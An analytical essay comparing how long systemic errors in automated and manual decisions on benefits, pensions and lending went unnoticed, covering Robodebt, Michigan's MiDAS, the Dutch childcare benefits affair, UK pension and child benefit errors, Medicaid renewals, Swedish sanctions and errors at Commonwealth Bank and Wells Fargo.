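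The Royal Commission is a better source. It heard from 115 people and received more than 958,000 documents from the government. In her preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes wrote that she had expected to learn how such a "patently unreliable methodology" became part of a government scheme, but was startled by how many other failures she found. In a passage reprinted in Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, she described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of legal foundation. She also criticised the institutional checks as ineffective, including the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office, which later investigated the job-seeker cancellations.

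Whether the government failed to notice the error or knew and carried on depends on whose knowledge counts. If the advice of November 2014 marks recognition, somebody in government knew about the problem eight months before the scheme began in July 2015, and all 52 months that followed were response lag. If only DHS's knowledge counts, and recognition came with the advice of March 2019, the detection lag was 44 months and the response lag was eight.

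The second version is too kind to DHS. Tribunal members were striking down averaging in cases about DHS's own debts, and officials could not have colluded to hide the legal defect unless at least some of them had noticed it. It is less clear exactly when they did. The first version is also weak, because the people running the program may not have seen the DSS advice in 2014. Still, the obstacle by then was that a known problem had not been passed on, and monitoring the program's output would not have fixed that.

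### Michigan: the same arithmetic, a graver charge

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency made nearly the same mistake, but it accused people of fraud. Its computer system, MiDAS, decided who qualified for benefits and whether recipients had cheated, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

One of its faulty steps was to average wages over a whole quarter. Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for six weeks, loses her job and claims unemployment benefits for the remaining seven weeks of the quarter. She truthfully reports that she earned nothing in those weeks. Her employer reports wages of $7,800 for the quarter, which averages $600 a week over 13 weeks, so she appears to have hidden $600 in every week she claimed. Robodebt would have sent her a bill, while Michigan could find her guilty of fraud, although an average cannot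 show that she intended to deceive anyone. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this averaging.

MiDAS identified fraud and assessed penalties from October 2013 to August 2015. Two years later the agency finished reviewing every fraud penalty from that period that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

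| Who had made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The program, followed by an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

That is about 44,000 reversals in 62,784 cases, or 70%. The agency reviewed all the unappealed cases, so these rates don't depend on a sample. But it was reviewing its own decisions, and it left out another 4,955 fraud cases that had already gone through appeals. Those were about 7% of the total, so most of the accused never reached a hearing.

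The reversal rate was much lower where an investigator had taken part. It isn't clear how much of this was due to the investigators, because the program may have referred a different kind of case to them. But they often missed errors caused by averaging wages. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published three months earlier, covers the first 14,454 reviews of cases with some staff involvement. The agency had reversed 6,872 of these findings, and averaged wages accounted for 72% of the reversals. So roughly a third of the reviewed fraud findings in which staff had taken part were reversed because of the averaging.

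Some reversals may reflect missing evidence rather than proof of innocence. The agency reversed a finding based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown, which the agency often had trouble getting. But it did not have the weekly figures when it made the original findings either, so their absence does little to justify those findings.

In August 2017 the agency also argued that, in most of the reversed cases, people had received money to which they were not entitled but had not intended to commit fraud. This may be true across all 62,784 cases, but it is hard to reconcile with the earlier breakdown. Where the only sign of unreported work was an average, the agency had not shown an overpayment, let alone an intention to cheat. Even if the agency was right, it had penalised people for fraud when they had not intended to cheat.

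People outside the agency helped expose the problem. Over the year before April 2016, FOX 17, a local television station, ran a series of reports about innocent people whom the system had accused and fined tens of thousands of dollars. The series may have begun before the automated findings stopped. The agency later acknowledged that US Representative Sander Levin, the state legislature and others had worked to call attention to the problems. In the autumn of 2015 it said employees would start double-checking the system's findings. In April 2016 Michigan's Auditor General reported that the agency still needed to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them of fraud. Without a clear explanation, people could hardly explain what the agency had got wrong.

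Michigan's fraud findings stopped in August 2015, 22 months after they began, a much shorter run than Robodebt's. The agency's account does not give the date when it recognized the fault, so we can't reliably separate the time it took to detect the problem from the time it took to respond. Nor does the account establish that Michigan knew all along, as some Australian officials did. Someone the program accused in 2013 could still have had a fraud finding on record in the summer of 2017, about two years after the findings stopped.

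Refunds are a poor measure of the harm. In the May 2017 figures, the agency owed a refund in only 13% of the reversed cases. In many of the others, it had never collected the penalty. By August it was refunding more than $20.8 million. The agency's count of the cases grew during the review, from roughly 50,000 in May to 62,784 in August, not including those already resolved on appeal.

### How much software did in the Dutch affair

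Software did less of the damage in the Dutch childcare benefits affair than in Robodebt, although the two are often discussed together as examples of automated government. Since 2005 the Dutch state has helped parents pay for childcare through an allowance. Toeslagen, the benefits division of the tax administration, pays it in advance and reclaims any excess later. The Ministry of Social Affairs is responsible for the policy.

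*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), the report of an inquiry by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, describes an "all-or-nothing" approach to recovering money. Toeslagen could reclaim the entire year's allowance if parents had not paid their full share of the childcare bill or if a signature was missing.

Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000. The allowance covers €10,000 and the parents should pay the other €2,000, but they pay only €1,500. A proportionate rule could cover the same five-sixths of the €11,500 paid, or €9,583, leaving the parents owing €417. Under the all-or-nothing approach they owed €10,000, most or all of which they had already spent on childcare. Poorer families received larger allowances, so they generally faced the largest demands.

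Toeslagen also acted against parents in groups. When it suspected fraud at a childcare provider or childminding agency, it could stop the allowances of all the families who used that business before looking at any of them individually. Senior officials spoke of an "80/20" approach, which assumed that 80% of the parents were at fault, but they had no figures to support the ratio. In the CAF 11 case, named after the anti-fraud team that investigated it, Toeslagen pursued the parents even though the team had consulted fiscal investigators and prosecutors and concluded that the childminding agency had not committed fraud.

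The tax administration then gave some parents a label of "intent or gross negligence", which removed their right to a repayment plan based on what they could afford. They had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, and if they failed, the administration could seize their cars or force the sale of their homes. Between 25,000 and 35,000 people received this label from 2012 to 2019. A later check of a sample found the label unjustified by 2020 standards in 94% of cases, a figure that includes cases with poor records or poor explanations. An internal memo of February 2016 had proposed labelling everyone who owed more than €3,000 in childcare allowance, without a check, to clear 7,000 requests for repayment plans quickly. What happened to that proposal was still unknown when the inquiry reported.

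None of these practices needed software, but a computer model helped choose which applications officials would examine by hand. It learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had discriminated from at least March 2016 to October 2018, because one indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Being selected was serious because, under the all-or-nothing approach, a family could lose a year's allowance after a closer look at its paperwork.

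The inquiry cannot show how much harm the model did, because Parliament left risk profiles that used nationality out of the inquiry's remit. The inquiry's focus on ministers, officials and courts is therefore not evidence that the model was unimportant. But Toeslagen had adopted the all-or-nothing approach by 2009, before it introduced the computer system that allowed these checks on a larger scale. Officials and judges could have ended that approach without changing the model.

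The law was also part of the cause. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills and is also the highest court in these disputes, recommended a hardship clause for unforeseen or distressing cases. The cabinet refused, arguing that Toeslagen had so many payments to make that it would have to process them mechanically, and that exceptions would disrupt the process.

It seems best to count all-or-nothing as an error rather than a harsh policy like the garnishee orders that emptied people's bank accounts in New South Wales. The inquiry found that neither the wording of the law nor the parliamentary debate showed that lawmakers had chosen this approach. Officials had read it into the law. But the Council of State shared this misreading until October 2019, so for most of the period an official who looked up the case law would have found the practice lawful.

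### Ten years of Dutch warnings

In 2009 Toeslagen asked the state's lawyer whether it could reduce an allowance to zero if parents had not paid their share. He replied that it could lower the allowance but should assess each case individually, and he thought a proportionate award was possible. He also called the strict approach "arguable". Toeslagen chose the strict approach and sought confirmation in court. The Council of State did not condemn the approach, and Toeslagen treated the rulings as a reason to continue. The rulings also made it hard for Toeslagen to change course unless the law or the case law changed.

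In late 2012 officials advised Weekers, the state secretary for finance (a junior minister), not to reclaim every year's allowance from parents in a case called Appelbloesem. Weekers wanted to go further and collect only the share the parents had failed to pay. On 19 December the Council of State upheld full recovery in another ruling. His officials then told him the law required full recovery, and he gave way.

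Officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs raised a similar concern with their minister, Asscher, in August 2013. Some providers had advertised "free childcare", and the officials felt full recovery was a very severe penalty for parents who did not know this was against the rules. In late 2014 tax officials told Weekers's successor, Wiebes, that the all-or-nothing approach could cause parents serious financial problems, and proposed collecting only the unpaid share. Wiebes agreed and offered to speak to Asscher if their officials could not settle the matter. Social Affairs officials did not want the change, but Wiebes forgot his offer and nobody reminded him.

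Toeslagen suffered its first real setback on 8 March 2017, when the Council of State ruled for a parent in the CAF 11 case. In August the National Ombudsman published a report on Toeslagen's disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families in that case. The report found that Toeslagen had denied them fair play and taken far too long to handle their objections, and it recommended an apology and compensation.

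Less than a month later, the government told parliament that it had found no sign of unnecessary harm to parents. Wiebes, who was responsible for the answer, later called it idiotic. His successor, Snel, took office in October 2017 and accepted his officials' account that CAF 11 was an isolated case and that they had solved or were solving its problems. Toeslagen would apologise to parents if a further check showed that they had been entitled to the money, but they would have to apply for damages themselves.

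Repeated questions from journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws led Toeslagen to re-examine the file. On 4 June 2019 Snel learned that the investigation behind CAF 11 had been too weak to justify treating the parents as potential fraudsters. He now wanted to compensate them, but the cabinet first sought advice from an outside committee, partly because it feared the legal and financial consequences of setting a precedent.

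The remaining practices ended only in the last months of that year. On 9 October Snel and his colleague at Social Affairs decided to work out a proportionate rule. On 23 October the Council of State abandoned its support for the all-or-nothing approach. In early November, after pressure from parliament, Snel paused forced debt collection in the other anti-fraud cases. On 14 November the advisory committee found "institutional bias" in the handling of CAF 11, and by 24 December the government had compensated 280 of the 287 parents in that case. The proportionate rule took effect on 25 December.

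Detection was hardly the problem with the all-or-nothing approach, since Toeslagen knew in 2009 that it had a choice and ministers heard about the consequences from 2012. By contrast, ministers knew that the "intent or gross negligence" label existed but did not learn in detail how officials applied it until October 2019. Officials below them had been applying it all along, and Toeslagen had enough information to see the pattern.

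Ministers and senior officials attributed the delay to the courts having upheld the practice, two ministries sharing responsibility, and the warnings having concerned particular fraud cases. Ministers also complained of a "clay layer" in the tax administration that kept information from reaching them. The inquiry accepted that these things had happened but rejected them as excuses. It pointed out that ministers had not asked whether the problem went beyond the cases in front of them.

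Toeslagen also had a financial reason to carry on. From 2013 it received €25 million for extra supervision, which it had to earn back every year by paying out less in unjustified allowances. Its managers worked towards that target until 2019.

### The memo that stayed in the division

The best-documented internal warning came from Palmen, a legal specialist whom Toeslagen had appointed in September 2016 to improve its professional standards. PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo-Palmen'* (2021) traces her memo from one recipient to the next. Two days after the Council of State's ruling of March 2017, she advised the division's managers to find a solution for the CAF 11 parents and compensate them. She added that nobody had consulted her before Toeslagen appealed against the lower court's decision, and that she would have advised against appealing. One of the managers had that sentence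 changed to say only that a different choice could or should have been made.

The managers discussed the memo at an away day on 14 March and decided to improve the procedures for fraud investigations and to negotiate with a lawyer who represented some of the parents. The lawyer wanted one settlement for all these clients and compensation for the damage. Toeslagen insisted that parents first hand over documents proving their claims, although the lawyer objected that demands for documents had caused much of the trouble. The lawyer suspended the talks in June. An attempt to revive them after the Ombudsman's report failed for the same reason.

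PwC found no sign that the memo left Toeslagen before June 2019. When Snel asked that month whether anyone had raised doubts earlier, Palmen sent the memo to a colleague, who forwarded it to three others. An official then asked a colleague not to save it in the finance ministry's document system, and later said this was to avoid confusion when reconstructing who had received it. A draft fact sheet mentioned the memo, but a different one replaced it a few days later. Interviewees thought the reference had probably been dropped because the memo had never reached the top officials.

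The same reasoning kept the memo from the parliamentary inquiry. In August 2020, Palmen sent it to the official collecting documents, who did not pass it on because the inquiry had asked for documents that had reached the deputy head of the tax administration or someone more senior. Middle managers had kept the warning to themselves, so the memo did not count as relevant. Members of parliament learned of it only because they found the reference in the old draft fact sheet. They asked for the memo and received a redacted copy in October 2020. They received the full text in December, after members of the inquiry had read the missing legal advice aloud at a public hearing.

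According to a report by members of the Tweede Kamer, PwC could not settle two important points about the role of senior officials and ministers, and in December 2022 the finance committee agreed to suggest that another parliamentary inquiry look into them.

In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), the state secretary agreed that much misery could have been avoided if officials had immediately done more in response to the 2017 memo. Toeslagen could plausibly have prevented much of it by dropping its demand for documents and settling with the parents. It is less clear that sending the memo to the minister would have been enough. Five months after the memo, the Ombudsman gave Wiebes much of the same information in a public report, and the CAF 11 parents still waited more than two years for compensation.

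## Benefits underpaid or stopped by mistake

People who received a Robodebt letter could see the sum they supposedly owed. The British government underpaid many pensioners for decades without sending them a similar notice, and their payments looked the same after the mistake as before it. When the government wrongly stopped thousands of families' child benefit in 2025, the parents could see that the money was missing, and the tax authority apologised within three months.

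### A pension that should have gone up

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays the State Pension to about 12.4 million people. For those who claimed before April 2016, the amount depends mainly on how many years of National Insurance contributions they have. Someone with a short record, usually a woman, could get an increase when her husband reached pension age or died, or when she turned 80.

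Joan, an invented pensioner, receives £50 a week. When she turns 80 in 2021, her pension should rise to £82.40 a week if she has lived in the country for ten of the past 20 years. According to *Investigation into the underpayment of State Pension* (2021), a report by the National Audit Office, parliament's spending watchdog, such increases often depended on a prompt. A caseworker had to set it on the pensioner's file in advance, and somebody had to act on it when it came up. If either step fails, Joan still gets £50 a week and loses almost £1,700 a year.

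Joan would have to know that there is a rule for people over 80 to notice the underpayment. A younger wife would need to know how many years she and her husband each had on their records, and when he reached pension age. A widow would have to work out how much of her husband's entitlement she should inherit. *Correcting State Pension underpayments may require DWP to bring in outside expertise*, a pensions commentary, argues that people cannot do these sums and rely entirely on the government to get them right. DWP caseworkers had to check at least three computer systems, and only a small group of specialists fully understood the rules.

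Asking DWP about a payment did not always uncover the error. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2021), the chair, Meg Hillier, described people who had reported a problem, been told there was none, and later learned that there was. The National Audit Office also thought DWP might have falsely reassured some pensioners who contacted it.

A pensioner who spotted a shortfall might not have been underpaid by mistake. If a wife reached pension age before her husband, and he reached it before 17 March 2008, she had to claim the increase in her pension herself. DWP does not count it as an error if she failed to claim and went on receiving too little. She can still claim, but DWP will backdate the increase by only 12 months. If her husband reached pension age on or after that date, DWP counts the missing increase as its own mistake, even if she never claimed it.

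### Prompts that staff missed

The computer contributed little to the errors. The National Audit Office attributed them to human error, repeated over many years. Caseworkers sometimes failed to set prompts, and DWP prioritised new claims over the prompts that did come up. When caseworkers dealt with those prompts, they made further mistakes because the instructions were hard to use and staff lacked training on complex cases.

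Computer Weekly's *Legacy, unautomated IT was root cause of human error in pensions underpayment* attributes the underpayments to the old systems instead. That is partly fair, because a program that held Joan's date of birth could have flagged her payment without anyone setting a reminder. In about 2005, DWP added a system that allowed more automatic triggers. But the earliest underpayment DWP found was from 1985, before the main program was introduced in the late 1980s.

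So this was not automated adjudication, and it is debatable whether it was one systemic error. A forgotten prompt is an ordinary clerical slip, but leaving prompts in a queue affects everyone in it, and a process that relies on a reminder set many years earlier will keep going wrong. Peter Schofield, DWP's most senior official, told MPs that the real solution was the simpler pension introduced in 2016, for which about 60% of new claims go through with no human involvement. That should end forgotten prompts, though a mistake in the new program could affect every claim under the same rule.

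DWP's checks were badly suited to finding the problem. From 2009 its quality checks concentrated on recent events in a case, such as a change of address, rather than whether the whole payment was right. These checks could miss a forgotten prompt because it left no event to check. DWP also sampled cases to measure fraud and error, but underpayments through official error were only about 0.3% of State Pension spending, so it focused on benefits with higher error rates.

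The errors affected roughly 0.9% of people drawing the pre-2016 pension. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about nine affected people, spread across the married, widowed and over-80 groups. Even if checkers had recognised all nine, DWP might still have missed the pattern, because it did not assess whether the individual errors it detected had a systemic cause.

Peter Grant, an MP and former internal auditor, pointed out that DWP had joined 13 data-matching exercises since 1996–97 to find people who were being overpaid. He suggested that it had given too little priority to underpayments. Schofield disagreed, citing DWP's earlier exercises to repay people. But Grant was asking whether anyone had looked for unknown underpayments, and those exercises seem to have been a different kind of work. In the one Schofield described at the hearing, DWP was correcting an underpayment it had known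 about since 2014.

### How the pension errors came to light

Individual pensioners raised some of the cases. The most prominent outsiders were Steve Webb, a former pensions minister who was by then a partner at the consultancy LCP, and Tanya Jefferies, a journalist at the website This is Money. From January 2020, they sent DWP examples. LCP's *Committee report shows DWP ‘failing to learn lessons’* (2022) says the errors first came to light through Webb and the website. LCP had an interest in crediting its own partner, but the National Audit Office and Hillier also gave the pair much of the credit. Schofield said DWP was also picking up signs from complaints and letters.

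DWP began to explore the "potential for error" in April 2020, and Webb and Jefferies published an estimate of the underpayments in May. In August DWP scanned its whole system and confirmed a significant problem. The lag for the oldest case was 35 years, so it hardly matters whether recognition is dated to April or August.

DWP had held the records needed to find somebody like Joan all along, but before this it had not thought it could scan the old system. Schofield told MPs that every few months it could now, for example, list everyone over 80 receiving less than £82.40 a week and look into each case.

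The estimates moved a good deal. In 2021 DWP thought it had underpaid 134,000 people and would have to pay out £1.05 billion. The Public Accounts Committee's *The Department for Work and Pensions’ Accounts 2021–22* records a new estimate of 237,000 people and £1.46 billion, after further scans. The final count in DWP's *State Pension underpayments* (2025), which covers reviews from January 2021 to March 2025, is 130,948 underpayments and £804.7 million:

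| Group | Underpayments found | Average arrears | Total repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married | 47,004 | £5,553 | £252.8 million |
| Widowed | 50,261 | £11,725 | £483.4 million |
| Over 80 | 33,683 | £2,203 | £68.5 million |

Some people died before DWP could pay them. According to the National Audit Office, DWP usually discards its files within four years of the pensioner's or spouse's death, so some old underpayments may never be counted.

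While correcting these errors, DWP found that Home Responsibilities Protection was missing from some people's National Insurance records. This scheme reduced the years of contributions that parents and carers needed for a basic pension if they reached pension age before April 2010. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority that keeps those records, did not know about the error until DWP pointed it out. By March 2025 DWP had identified 12,379 resulting underpayments and paid arrears of about £104 million. When MPs asked why it kept finding problems, DWP answered that this proved it was "looking hard enough". That is a reasonable answer, but it also implies that DWP could have found this error earlier if it had looked earlier.

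### Child benefit and the flights home

HMRC also pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose their entitlement, but HMRC may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and 16th birthday. Overpayments can therefore continue for years, and recipients have little reason to report them.

To find these parents, HMRC had the Home Office compare benefit records with data on air passengers. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains how this went wrong. The Home Office flagged claimants who appeared to have left the country for at least 12 weeks, and HMRC stopped their payments and asked for proof that they lived in the UK. But airlines send passenger details before departure, so a family that cancelled its holiday at the last minute could appear to have left. A family that flew out and came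 back by ferry appeared never to have returned, as did people in Northern Ireland who flew back to Dublin and drove across the border.

In a pilot in 2024, experienced staff first checked payroll records and excluded anyone who still seemed to be employed in the UK. For the wider rollout in August 2025, HMRC moved this check to the end of the process. It told the auditors that experienced staff were unavailable and that the check was too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. In its written answer to UK Parliament (2025), the government instead said the change was made to "streamline the process".

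The travel data had also grown from one year to five, which HMRC had not planned. The share of claimants flagged stayed about the same, so HMRC did not notice the change until after the rollout had begun. The longer period made the system more likely to flag a parent for an absence that ended before the child was born.

HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. By April 2026 it had confirmed that 38% were ineligible, while 59% had either proved eligible or been dropped from the review after the payroll check. Some of that 59% may not have been entitled, because HMRC had started to accept confirmation by telephone without documents.

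HMRC says its staff, not a computer, made each decision to suspend payments. The OECD's *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands* (2025) nevertheless lists the case as an AI incident, with an AI-generated explanation. HMRC is probably right about who made the decisions, but once the payroll check was gone, staff had little other evidence for checking a match in the travel data.

The number of calls rose quickly, but the number of calls per open enquiry rose much less:

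| Week beginning (2025) | Open enquiries | Calls from claimants | Calls per 100 enquiries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 August | 871 | 85 | 10 |
| 8 September | 1,755 | 141 | 8 |
| 29 September | 8,668 | 1,131 | 13 |
| 13 October | 16,850 | 2,156 | 13 |
| 27 October | 20,004 | 3,205 | 16 |

In mid-August, claimants were already calling nearly as often as in October. But 85 calls a week are easy to overlook, and HMRC expected more calls as it opened more enquiries. Its total count of child benefit complaints did not rise. Around mid-October, HMRC realised it had to act, as calls increased and MPs and journalists took up cases. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* mentions reports of hundreds of affected households in Northern Ireland and later reports of affected families across Britain.

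The detection lag was therefore about ten weeks. HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October, about two weeks after detection. Its busiest week, with 5,240 new enquiries, began on 20 October. By mid-November it had restored 5,327 payments based on payroll records.

In the 2024 pilot, HMRC suspended payments to 3,656 claimants, of whom 1,411 (39%) turned out to be eligible. These wrongful suspensions did not lead HMRC to reconsider the method. It considered the results a success, because its other child benefit enquiries found even fewer ineligible claimants. It knew that the method would catch eligible families and expected them to face only a small administrative burden. August 2025 seems the better start date for the error, because that was when HMRC removed the check meant to compensate for gaps in the travel data. But the gaps were there from the start of the pilot, so the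 error could also be dated from March 2024, which would make the detection lag 19 months.

### Medicaid and the household test

States run Medicaid, the American public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. For three years during the pandemic, they stopped removing people from it. When they resumed, federal rules required them to check eligibility first against data they already held, and to renew automatically anyone those data showed to be eligible.

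Murez (2023) explains in *Medicaid reinstated for nearly 500,000 children and families* that some states reviewed whole families as a unit, although children can qualify at higher household incomes than adults. Suppose a mother earns $2,500 a month, and the income limit is $2,000 for her and $3,500 for her son. The state's wage data show that the son still qualifies, but because his mother does not, the program does not renew his coverage automatically either. The state asks the family for paperwork, and if nobody returns it, he loses his insurance.

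On 30 August 2023, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, told every state to check whether its system had this fault. Three weeks later, 29 states and Washington, D.C. had reported that theirs did. According to CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023), nearly 500,000 people would get their coverage back. Becker's *Medicaid coverage to be reinstated for 500,000 people improperly disenrolled* adds that Nevada and Pennsylvania each estimated more than 100,000 people affected. CMS had no figure for how many of those affected overall were children.

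CMS credited its parent department's "swift action" but did not say who first noticed the fault, so it could have been families, state staff or federal officials. The error went unnoticed for less than eight months, counting from the end of the pause earlier that year. If states had been using the same code before the pandemic, the error is older, and the pause would have hidden it by keeping everyone insured.

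A family may discover that it has lost health insurance only at a clinic or pharmacy, and even then the mistake is hard to see. A mother whose son lost cover after she didn't return a form would probably blame herself, and would have no reason to suspect that he should never have needed the form. The states had the information to check whether he did, but most of those with the fault seem to have reported it only after CMS asked.

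### Missing letters in Sweden

Staff at the Swedish Public Employment Service found an error when certain letters they expected the computer to produce for claimants did not appear. Wills reports this in *Sweden*, an article based largely on an investigation by the public broadcaster SVT.

The system checked whether unemployed people in certain programmes had met their obligations, including a monthly activity report, and issued warnings or withheld money if they had not. The staff's review in 2018 found that 10% to 15% of the system's decisions were probably wrong, which would be 50,000 to 75,000 of the 500,000 automated decisions it had made about warnings and sanctions. The agency blamed faults in its website and problems registering reports that people had submitted by hand, among other things.

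Some claimants could notice an error more easily than others. A claimant who had sent in a report and then lost money for not sending it would know that the agency was wrong. A mistaken warning that cost nothing was easier to ignore, and a claimant was unlikely to notice a missing letter if she did not know it was due. An employee who knew what the system normally produced was more likely to notice that the letter was missing.

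Wills says it is unclear when the problem started, so nobody can calculate the detection lag. The agency switched the system off in autumn 2018 and put officials back on the work, but it did not tell the public until SVT reported the story the following year. It then promised corrections only to people who contacted it, which would have been difficult for anyone unaware of the error. Employees had found the fault, but three weeks before the news came out, the agency announced that it was laying off up to 4,500 of its 13,500 employees because of a budget cut.

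### Comparing the delays

| Error | What the victims could see | Counted from | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK pensions, oldest case | An unchanged payment | 1985 | 35 years |
| UK pensions, wives whose husbands reached pension age after them | An unchanged payment | March 2008 | 12 years |
| Swedish sanctions | A warning or lost payment, or no letter | Unknown | Unknown |
| Medicaid renewals | Lost insurance, with a plausible reason | End of the pause in 2023 | Less than 8 months |
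| HMRC child benefit | A stopped payment and a demand for evidence | August 2025 | About 10 weeks |

The known lags are shorter where the victims could see more, but the cases also differ in how many people were affected each week. DWP's underpayments built up over 35 years, at an average of about 70 new cases a week. HMRC wrongly stopped payments to roughly 1,100 families a week, and many of them complained to the same organisation at the same time. During the pilot, HMRC wrongly stopped payments to about 30 families a week. Those families could see their loss just as clearly, but HMRC did not change course. Perhaps a visible error is noticed quickly only when it affects many people at once. Even an error that is noticed may not end quickly. Robodebt's letters were plain enough, yet the scheme ran for more than four years.

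These four cases were chosen because they became known, so they can suggest a pattern but not prove one. Auditors and journalists are unlikely to write about a silent error that a clerk finds and corrects within a week, so silent errors may look slower to detect than they are. The sample also leaves out silent errors that nobody has found, which would make the average detection time longer.

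## Errors in credit and insurance decisions

When a lender's systemic error gives applicants what they asked for, nobody outside the lender has a reason to complain, at least at first. Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's four largest banks, made such an error for just over four years.

### An overdraft calculator that left out the rent

A personal overdraft lets a customer spend more than the account holds, up to a limit. Commonwealth Bank used a program called a serviceability calculator to estimate whether an applicant could afford one. According to ASIC's *16-308MR CBA pays $180,000 in penalties and will write off $2.5 million* (2016), a programming error made the calculator replace some applicants' declared expenses with $0 for housing and a benchmark for living expenses. The benchmark was sometimes much lower than the applicant's own figure.

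Dev, a hypothetical applicant, earns $3,000 a month after tax and declares $1,200 in rent and $2,000 in other expenses, so he is $200 short every month. The faulty calculator uses $0 for his rent and, say, $1,400 for his other expenses. It then shows a monthly surplus of $1,600, and the bank approves his overdraft.

Some applicants declared expenses greater than their income. Between July 2011 and September 2015, Commonwealth Bank approved personal overdrafts for 9,577 people whom it would otherwise have refused, and gave another 1,152 a higher limit than it otherwise would have. The bank said these were fewer than 2% of its personal overdraft customers (Commonwealth Bank, 2016).

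The error made applicants look better off than they were, so it produced wrong approvals rather than wrong refusals. A customer who receives the overdraft he applied for has little reason to ask the bank to check its calculations. His trouble starts later, because the bank can demand repayment at any time, and ASIC was concerned that these customers could not repay without substantial hardship. If the bank did demand repayment, Dev would probably blame himself for borrowing too much, since he would have no way of knowing about the $0.

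Unpaid overdrafts could have alerted the bank, but the increase may have been small. Suppose 5% of ordinary overdraft customers failed to repay, and 20% of the wrongly approved ones. With 2% of customers wrongly approved, the overall rate would rise from 5% to 5.3%. The overdraft business also grew from 120,000 customers in 2011 to 550,000 three years later, according to The New Daily's *Royal Commission* (2018), which covers the bank's evidence to the Hayne Royal Commission, a public inquiry into misconduct in Australian finance. A bank that takes on so many new borrowers expects its losses to vary. Three-quarters of the overdrafts were for less than $500, so a single loss was unlikely to stand out.

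The bank's sample checks of its lending decisions also missed the error. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because even a sample of 50 overdrafts a month would have included about 50 affected customers over the whole period. The checkers probably reviewed some of the wrong decisions without comparing the calculator's figures with the application form. A list of applicants who declared rent but whom the calculator assessed at $0 would have exposed the error at any time after July 2011.

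A new manager found the error while reviewing the overdraft business. The bank became aware of the problem in September 2015, after a detection lag of about 50 months, and fixed it 18 days later. The bank's public statement suggests that it found the error unprompted, while ASIC notes that the bank reported the matter after an ASIC surveillance. Both may be right, since the regulator's interest could have led to the manager's review.

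The bank wrote off about $2.5 million in overdraft balances, or roughly $230 per affected customer, and paid $180,000 in penalties. Under Australian law, paying such a penalty is not an admission of guilt, but the bank does not dispute the error.

ANZ, another of the big four, did something similar in late 2014 and early 2015. It offered overdrafts of $500 to $1,000 to 331,000 customers who had not asked for one, without first looking into their finances. Only 2,992 accepted, and The New Daily does not mention any complaint from them. The offers broke the rules on lending, but they came from a sales decision, not a calculation error.

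### A complaint about 33.94% interest

Commonwealth Bank learned of another error from a customer and took far longer to fix it. According to iTnews' *CBA admits it took years to fix a code problem*, accounts with one type of business overdraft took interest rates from two computer systems and charged both. Customers who expected to pay 16% interest paid 33.94%.

ASIC's *CBA liable for overcharged interest* (2021) records that the Federal Court declared the bank's conduct misleading on 12,119 occasions when it charged customers more interest than it had told them they would pay. The conduct that the bank admitted in court ran from December 2014 to March 2018. The bank had found in August 2013, after a customer complained at a branch that year, that the error affected other holders of the same product. Counting from that August, the response lag was more than four and a half years.

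One possible reason for the difference is that the overdraft calculator had a mistake in one program, while the double interest came from two systems that each supplied a valid rate. Another is the bank's incentives, since wrong approvals exposed it to bad debts, but the extra interest was income until somebody made the bank return it. We can't tell from these two cases how much each reason mattered, but they do show that an early complaint from an alert customer is not enough to end an error quickly.

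### Legal fees and lost homes at Wells Fargo

The American bank Wells Fargo made the opposite mistake to the overdraft calculator's, refusing mortgage modifications to people who qualified. A modification changes the terms of a mortgage to make the payments affordable for a borrower who has fallen behind. Wells Fargo used an underwriting tool to help decide who should get one. Fortune (2018) reports that the tool overestimated the lawyers' fees of homeowners in foreclosure, the process by which a lender takes the home.

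Suppose a tool adds these fees to the debt and offers a modification only if the new payment is at most $1,000 a month. A borrower owes $200,000 and has run up $3,000 in fees. The payment on $203,000 over 30 years at 4% interest is $969 a month, so she qualifies. If the tool mistakenly puts her fees at $12,000, the payment rises to $1,012 and she doesn't qualify. The real test may have worked differently, but a mistake in one such input changes the decision only for borrowers close to the limit.

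Wells Fargo disclosed in August 2018, in a quarterly report, that the tool it used to decide which mortgages to modify had an error. Fortune's *Wells Fargo May Have Accidentally Foreclosed 400 Homes* (2018) gives the bank's first estimate, that it had failed to modify the mortgages of about 625 customers who qualified and had foreclosed on about 400 of them. In November the bank raised the figures to 870 customers and 545 foreclosures, after a wider internal review found a related error in the same tool. Together the errors ran from March 2010 to April 2018 and led the bank to wrongly refuse about nine customers a month.

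All the borrowers could see that the bank had refused or not offered them a modification. But a borrower already in foreclosure has little reason to suspect an error, and none of them could see the inflated fee inside the tool. Nine such people a month, spread across a national bank, were unlikely to find one another or noticeably increase its complaints. The error was about as hard to notice as an underpaid pension, but its consequences were far more serious.

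WFAE (2018), a public radio station in North Carolina, says that more than half of the 870 lost their homes because of the mistakes. This is probably an overstatement, because some people default again after a modification, and some of the 545 might have lost their homes anyway. No one can say how many, since the bank never gave them a modification.

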